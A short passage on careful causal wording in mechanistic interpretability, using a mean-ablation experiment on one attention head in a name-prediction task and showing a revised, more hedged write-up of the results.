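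The word "cause" still needs care because, as Joshi and colleagues point out, an average effect doesn't show that a component was necessary for any particular answer. They consider such counterfactual claims hard to establish, but for a single head it is fairly easy, because the researcher can run the same sentence again with the head's output replaced, and the network's code determines everything that follows. With head 7's output replaced, the model still prefers "Mary" on 96% of the sentences it originally got right, so under this replacement the head was necessary for the correct answer on only 4% of them.

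The version that remains is longer and weaker:

"We merged heads with the same query–key product and replaced each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. Replacing head 7 reduced the lead of 'Mary' over 'John' from 4.0 to 2.2 logits, the largest reduction for any single head. Head 7 also had the largest effect in eight of ten sentence templates. With its output replaced, the model still preferred 'Mary' on 96% of the sentences it had got right."
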